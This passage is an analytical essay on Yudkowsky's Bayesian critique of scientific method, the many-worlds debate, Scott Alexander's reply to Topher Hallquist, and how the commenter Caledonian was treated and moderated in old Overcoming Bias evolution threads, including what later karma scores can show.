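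Tanksley drew the contrast differently, saying that scientists want a model that explains the probabilities while a Bayesian needs no model. This is mistaken, because calculating a likelihood ratio requires a hypothesis that assigns a probability to the data. His complaint that many-worlds could be a poor model and still satisfy a Bayesian was stronger, because a short description is not always a good explanation.

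Bayesians can also test their models in a way the odds formula leaves out. In *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation of Bayes*, the statistician Gelman (2015) complained that people debating Popper's ideas seemed not to know that Bayesian models "can and should be checked". Suppose the only two hypotheses about a coin are that it is fair and that it lands heads 60% of the time. Over 100 tosses, it alternates perfectly between heads and tails. The 50 heads favour the fair coin by about 8 to 1, but a fair coin would almost never alternate like that. Comparing the two hypotheses with each other could not show that both are wrong, but someone who looks at the order of the tosses will reject both.

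Supporters of theories that nobody can test directly also argue that these theories follow from testable ones. In a *New Scientist* article that Yudkowsky quotes in *Changing the Definition of Science*, the cosmologist Max Tegmark argues that quantum theory and general relativity imply a multiverse, so physicists can test the idea by testing those two theories. This works if the tested theories do imply the extra worlds. But believers in collapse use the same successful predictions and deny that these imply many worlds, so the argument assumes what they dispute.

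Much of the conflict goes away if individuals use the 1,024 to 1 odds and the demand for a test applies to institutions. Experts start from different priors and will not agree on the odds, but they can agree in advance on what an experiment would show. A physicist may privately favor many-worlds while a journal still asks for a prediction that distinguishes it from rival interpretations. Yudkowsky's advice was mainly for individuals and does not require the journal to change.

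### How much a few observations can settle

Later that month Yudkowsky supported his case with a story. In *That Alien Message*, a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140 sees stars brighten and dim in a pattern that carries about one bit a second. After a month and a half it has 4,194,304 bits, from which its scientists begin to work out the physics of another universe. They eventually outwit the beings who sent the message. Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claimed that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

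He says that, in theory, each new bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability on average. Twenty bits could in principle single out one hypothesis among about a million equally likely ones, so a few observations can greatly narrow the search if the right hypothesis is already on the list and someone has the computing power to check them all.

But the scientists in the story also rely on tests. After years of work they have two leading theories. In one, the pattern is a projection of five-dimensional objects. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. They cannot choose between the theories until a second message arrives ten years later, when its first 128 bits count decisively against the automaton. Meanwhile, they show new students only 32 of the first message's 256 rows and judge the students' models by how well they predict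 the other 224. They assume that complicated models fitted to all the rows at once are probably worthless.

The story makes it plausible that clever people can extract far more from data than they usually do. But it also strongly supports a defender of science, because its characters settle their main dispute with a new observation. No such observation is available in the many-worlds case.

### Hallquist and Alexander

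Some years later the blogger Topher Hallquist accused LessWrong of being "against scientific rationality", and Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* on Slate Star Codex. Alexander thought the charge about quantum mechanics was potentially the strongest, because Yudkowsky was so confident on a question that divides leading physicists. Alexander declined to argue the physics, but pointed out that David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing at Oxford, was just as confident.

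Hallquist accepted that many-worlds was a reasonable position but objected that Yudkowsky had not sent readers to the physicists who disagreed. Alexander found a comment in which Yudkowsky told readers to check a textbook, read Richard Feynman's *QED* and ask a physicist they trusted. That answers Hallquist's objection fairly well, but not Caledonian's, because asking other people to look for errors is the social process that perfect Bayesians were supposed not to need.

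Yudkowsky also said he was relying mostly on the fact that none of Hanson, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and several thousand readers had told him his physics was wrong. How strongly their silence counts as evidence depends on how likely they were to report an error. If that chance was 80%, their silence cuts the odds of an error to a fifth of their earlier value, but if it was 10%, their silence barely changes them. A physicist who believes in collapse could also have read the whole series without finding a wrong equation, because the disagreement is about what the equations mean.

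Hallquist came closer to Caledonian on another subject, Yudkowsky's supposed solution to the problem of consciousness. He wrote that even top experts make mistakes and need other experts to check their work. Alexander called Hallquist's argument an isolated demand for rigour, because Hallquist held his own strong opinions without such checks and had dismissed a book defending Thomas Aquinas after twenty pages. Hallquist may have been inconsistent, but that is no reason to think that he, Yudkowsky or anyone else can do without the checks. Alexander himself found Yudkowsky overconfident much of the time. When he said so, Yudkowsky referred him to an essay, which did not persuade him. It argued that people who understand probability can keep track of their uncertainty privately, without worrying much about displaying it.

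## The tone of the exchanges and how others treated Caledonian

In the evolution threads of November 2007, Caledonian disputed Yudkowsky's low opinion of natural selection and attributed it to personal discomfort. A comment to Yudkowsky under *An Alien God* says it really bothers him that "a mindless, unthinking process is smarter than you". A later commenter quotes the line and credits it to Caledonian.

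Recovering irrationalist replied "I wouldn't go that far!" and then made a gentler version of the same accusation, that Yudkowsky leaned towards "Faith in Flawlessness" and against anything random. Yudkowsky asked where this idea came from and whether Recovering irrationalist had read the part about the retina. Recovering irrationalist allowed that the impression might be mistaken and apologised for any offence, and the two went on arguing. Yudkowsky's first reply also answered two other commenters by name, but not Caledonian. (One copy leaves that reply unsigned, but another commenter quotes from it as Eliezer's words.)

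Both critics were guessing at Yudkowsky's feelings, but Recovering irrationalist also gave him a question to discuss, whether designs with checks and balances survive surprises better than toasters do. Yudkowsky could answer Caledonian's remark only by admitting that he was bothered or denying it, and a denial could easily be taken as more evidence that he was. By Yudkowsky's own rule about evidence, the post gave the guess little support, because someone who resented evolution's power and someone who simply believed the arithmetic would both have called evolution a poor designer.

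### "How that must vex you!"

Caledonian's longest taunt came in the comments on *The Wonder of Evolution*. After praising evolution, Caledonian wrote that almost the entire universe was indifferent to "your existence", that no stars would herald a birth and no suns would dim at a death, and ended with "How that must vex you!" The attribution is based on the next two comments, which both address Caledonian. The second replies to "the first half of your post", which fits a comment half about design and half about cosmic indifference.

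Yudkowsky had also been harsh in his post. He mocked people who praise evolution to show which side they are on, giving them the line "Look at me, I'm pledging my allegiance to science!" Caledonian then called evolution "unspeakably powerful", the kind of praise Yudkowsky had ridiculed. This may partly explain why the exchange was heated. Caledonian's mockery was more personal, however, because Yudkowsky had aimed his at an attitude.

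The first reply said that evolution is contingent and so are we, and asked "what's your point?" The question was reasonable, since Yudkowsky had just described the first replicator as a pure accident and was unlikely to be upset that no star had announced him. The second reply addressed the argument about design before adding that the taunting was "not useful" and should stop.

Caledonian dropped the taunt about people's feelings for one comment, conceding that nobody could guess what humans might design in a billion years and moving on to genetic algorithms. An opponent then brought up the remarks on specialness again at the end of a reply about models and planning, calling it annoying to "smugly point out things" that everyone already knew. In the same reply, the opponent accused Caledonian of "genuflecting at a sacred mystery, not being rational".

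The charge that Caledonian worshipped a mystery was partly fair. Caledonian had said that evolution would always have a power that "no amount of rational analysis can even approach", which treats that power as beyond study before anyone has tried to measure it. But Caledonian had also described evolution as mindless trial and error and pointed to computer programs that work the same way, which someone who worshipped a mystery would be unlikely to do.

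Reverence alone did not always offend readers of the post. When LessWrong members discussed it again in October 2011, in *[SEQ RERUN] The Wonder of Evolution*, one wrote at length about an "almost religious" amazement that so little had produced so much, from the first stars to living cells. Another reader thanked the writer, and nobody mentioned Caledonian. However, the writer had not claimed that evolution beat human designers and had not jeered at anyone.

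When accused of smugness, Caledonian replied that it is very important to point out things that people know "but choose to ignore", and added, "The annoyingness is just a bonus."

The first half of this is a decent defence, especially on a blog about bias. People often accept a fact and then reason as if it were false, and a reminder can help them even if it tells them nothing new. But Caledonian never pointed to any sign that Yudkowsky was ignoring the universe's indifference, and the defence depends on that. The second half weakens the defence further, because someone who saw annoyance as an unwanted side effect of a useful reminder would try to limit it, and Caledonian was pleased with it.

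By then both sides had sharpened their tone. The opponent had called evolution stupid, and Caledonian replied that its stupidity was "still smarter than the most brilliant human". When told that evolution hadn't built Caledonian's computer, Caledonian asked "Which one?", counting the brain as a second computer. The joke also served the argument by raising the comparison between brains and machines that the next reply took up. Caledonian's remark "How that must vex you!" added nothing to the argument.

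When a commenter in the thread calls someone's reasoning "somewhat lacking by the standards of this community", they are rebuking the person who credited evolution with everything humans build, not Caledonian.

### A quieter thread

Caledonian behaved differently in the thread under Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), published on 3 November. In the first of two comments, Caledonian quoted Yudkowsky's sentence about waiting 768 rounds of testing for a 3% improvement, explained when such a wait might be worthwhile, and ended with "Rationality is unspeakably powerful, but it's not everything." Caledonian had called evolution "unspeakably powerful" in the other thread, so this was a softening, or at least it praised the two more evenly.

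This time other commenters objected too. Doug_S. had already quoted the same sentence as Caledonian and made much the same objection, and Cyan soon added that genetic algorithms could succeed where engineers lacked the knowledge to design something. Yudkowsky answered them together, under the heading "Everyone". Parts of his answer were in capitals, including an order not to learn about genetic algorithms from business books "PRAISING THE VALUE OF CHAOS". He granted that the programs could compete with humans on some small, well-defined problems, but wrote that they "suck like a vacuum cleaner" at designing anything larger. This was ruder than anything Caledonian had written in the thread, although Yudkowsky aimed it at a method and its admirers rather than at any one commenter.

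Caledonian's second comment made the telos objection to his remark about the Cambrian explosion. Its closing line contained one small dig, "Evolution seems to have you outnumbered."

In his next comment, Yudkowsky answered Robin Hanson, who had asked whether a gene counts as fixed only when every member of the population has it. Yudkowsky believed so, and explained why this was less extreme than it sounded. An eye may need at least 100 genes. If each were independently present in 99% of the population, only about 37% of people would have the full set (0.99^100). He added that he didn't know offhand how to calculate the time a gene takes to reach half the population.

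This was not necessarily a snub to Caledonian, since Hanson had asked first and his question was short and had a definite answer. Yudkowsky was also willing to answer people who teased him. Another commenter, Felix, joked that evolution had produced cow pies while humans in four hundred years had produced "millions of My Little Pony dolls", and asked whether the calculations gave only a lower bound. Yudkowsky ignored the joke and answered the question.

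Still, he wrote two more comments in the thread after answering Hanson, and neither addressed the telos objection. Both replied to Recovering irrationalist, who had earlier called the post excellent and now quoted a passage against it "in the interests of appropriate uncertainty". In the passage, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that because mutations are random, the limits of an engineer's intelligence don't constrain evolution, which can therefore find solutions that only "a superhuman, omniscient engineer" could have designed on purpose.

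This is close to what Caledonian had been saying under *The Wonder of Evolution*. Yudkowsky replied "Yes", and said that Tooby and Cosmides had ended up on the wrong side of a different argument, about human biases. He added that none of his heroes lived up to his standard of perfection, which was annoying "because it means I have to do it". Recovering irrationalist then asked how far the mind consists of specialised parts, and got a full paragraph in answer.

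Twice in these threads, Recovering irrationalist put forward a view close to Caledonian's, and both times this led to a conversation with Yudkowsky. Being polite, quoting a paper Yudkowsky was known to admire, and asking questions he had already written about probably all helped, but two cases are too few to separate their effects. Despite Yudkowsky's silence toward Caledonian, other commenters replied at length to Caledonian's arguments about design.

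### Verdicts and moderation

In these exchanges, people criticized particular comments by Caledonian, objecting to a taunt, smugness, reverence for evolution and, in Vladimir Nesov's case in May 2008, disagreement without an explanation. None of them judged Caledonian's contributions as a whole. Nobody defended the taunts, although several people shared the views that came with them. Under *The Wonder of Evolution*, one commenter told readers who wanted to stay unbiased about the commenters not to follow a certain link and search for names, then declined to apologize for mentioning it. This may be a hint about somebody's reputation elsewhere, but the comment names nobody.

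These threads show no moderator warning, deletion or ban aimed at Caledonian. The instruction to stop taunting cites no rule and threatens no penalty. Its unnamed writer had just replied to Caledonian's argument, which suggests the writer was not about to ban Caledonian.

Yudkowsky later argued for much firmer treatment of troublesome commenters. In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, which *[SEQ RERUN] Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* dates to 21 April 2009, he compared a good online community to a garden and described what happens when a fool joins. He wrote that the fool does more damage if he is "just articulate enough" that the regulars feel they must correct him, because he then dominates the conversation. Good members leave, other fools arrive, and the members who might have stopped this are too worried about censorship to act.

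Some of this resembles the thread under *The Wonder of Evolution*, where Caledonian wrote three comments and at least four others answered them. But Yudkowsky names no one in the essay, and other details don't fit Overcoming Bias well. He writes of having seen communities decay "over and over" while he urged their moderators to do more, which is a strange way to describe a blog where he was one of the two main writers. He also mentions Usenet, an older network of discussion groups, and says he got the idea for the essay while reading a comment on LessWrong. The essay is therefore poor evidence of what he thought about Caledonian, though it is good evidence of his views on moderation in 2009.

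It is harder to say whether his advice would have suited Caledonian's case. The replies to Caledonian include some of the best comments in the thread, such as the argument that a process without a model cannot plan, and nobody would have written them without Caledonian's comments to answer. A defender of the essay would say that this counts only the benefits. Readers who left because they were tired of the bickering did not write comments explaining why, so the thread does not show how many there were. But a moderator could have avoided most of that loss by cutting the jeer and leaving the argument, since Caledonian had put them in separate paragraphs.

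### What the karma scores can show

In a September 2025 copy of the 3 November thread, Caledonian's first comment has a score of 3 and the second, which raises the telos objection, has a score of 0. Like all karma on the old threads, these scores come only from later readers.

Even for those readers, the scores are a rough guide. A score is a net total, so a 3 could come from three votes in favour or from many votes on both sides that nearly cancelled out. The score of 0 for the remark about being outnumbered is weak evidence of a cool reception, because Michael G.R.'s congratulations to Yudkowsky also stand at 0, as does a comment by Mike Johnson calling one paragraph of the post "fantastic". Readers who really disliked a comment could push it much lower. Five comments in the thread stand between −5 and −20, and the site hides them until a reader clicks, but it does not hide Caledonian's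 two.

Doug_S. quoted the same sentence as Caledonian and made nearly the same objection, and both comments have a score of 3. Later readers do not seem to have marked Caledonian's comment down because of who wrote it, at least on this occasion, when the comment was polite.

Low scores elsewhere would need to be read more cautiously. In the 2009 essay, Yudkowsky addressed LessWrong readers who hesitate to downvote a comment because they suspect that they merely disagree with it or dislike its author. He told them that nine times out of ten the comment really is low-quality, and that they should trust themselves and vote. A reader who took this advice in the old threads could have downvoted Caledonian for a bad argument, an unwelcome conclusion or an irritating manner, and the score would look the same in each case.
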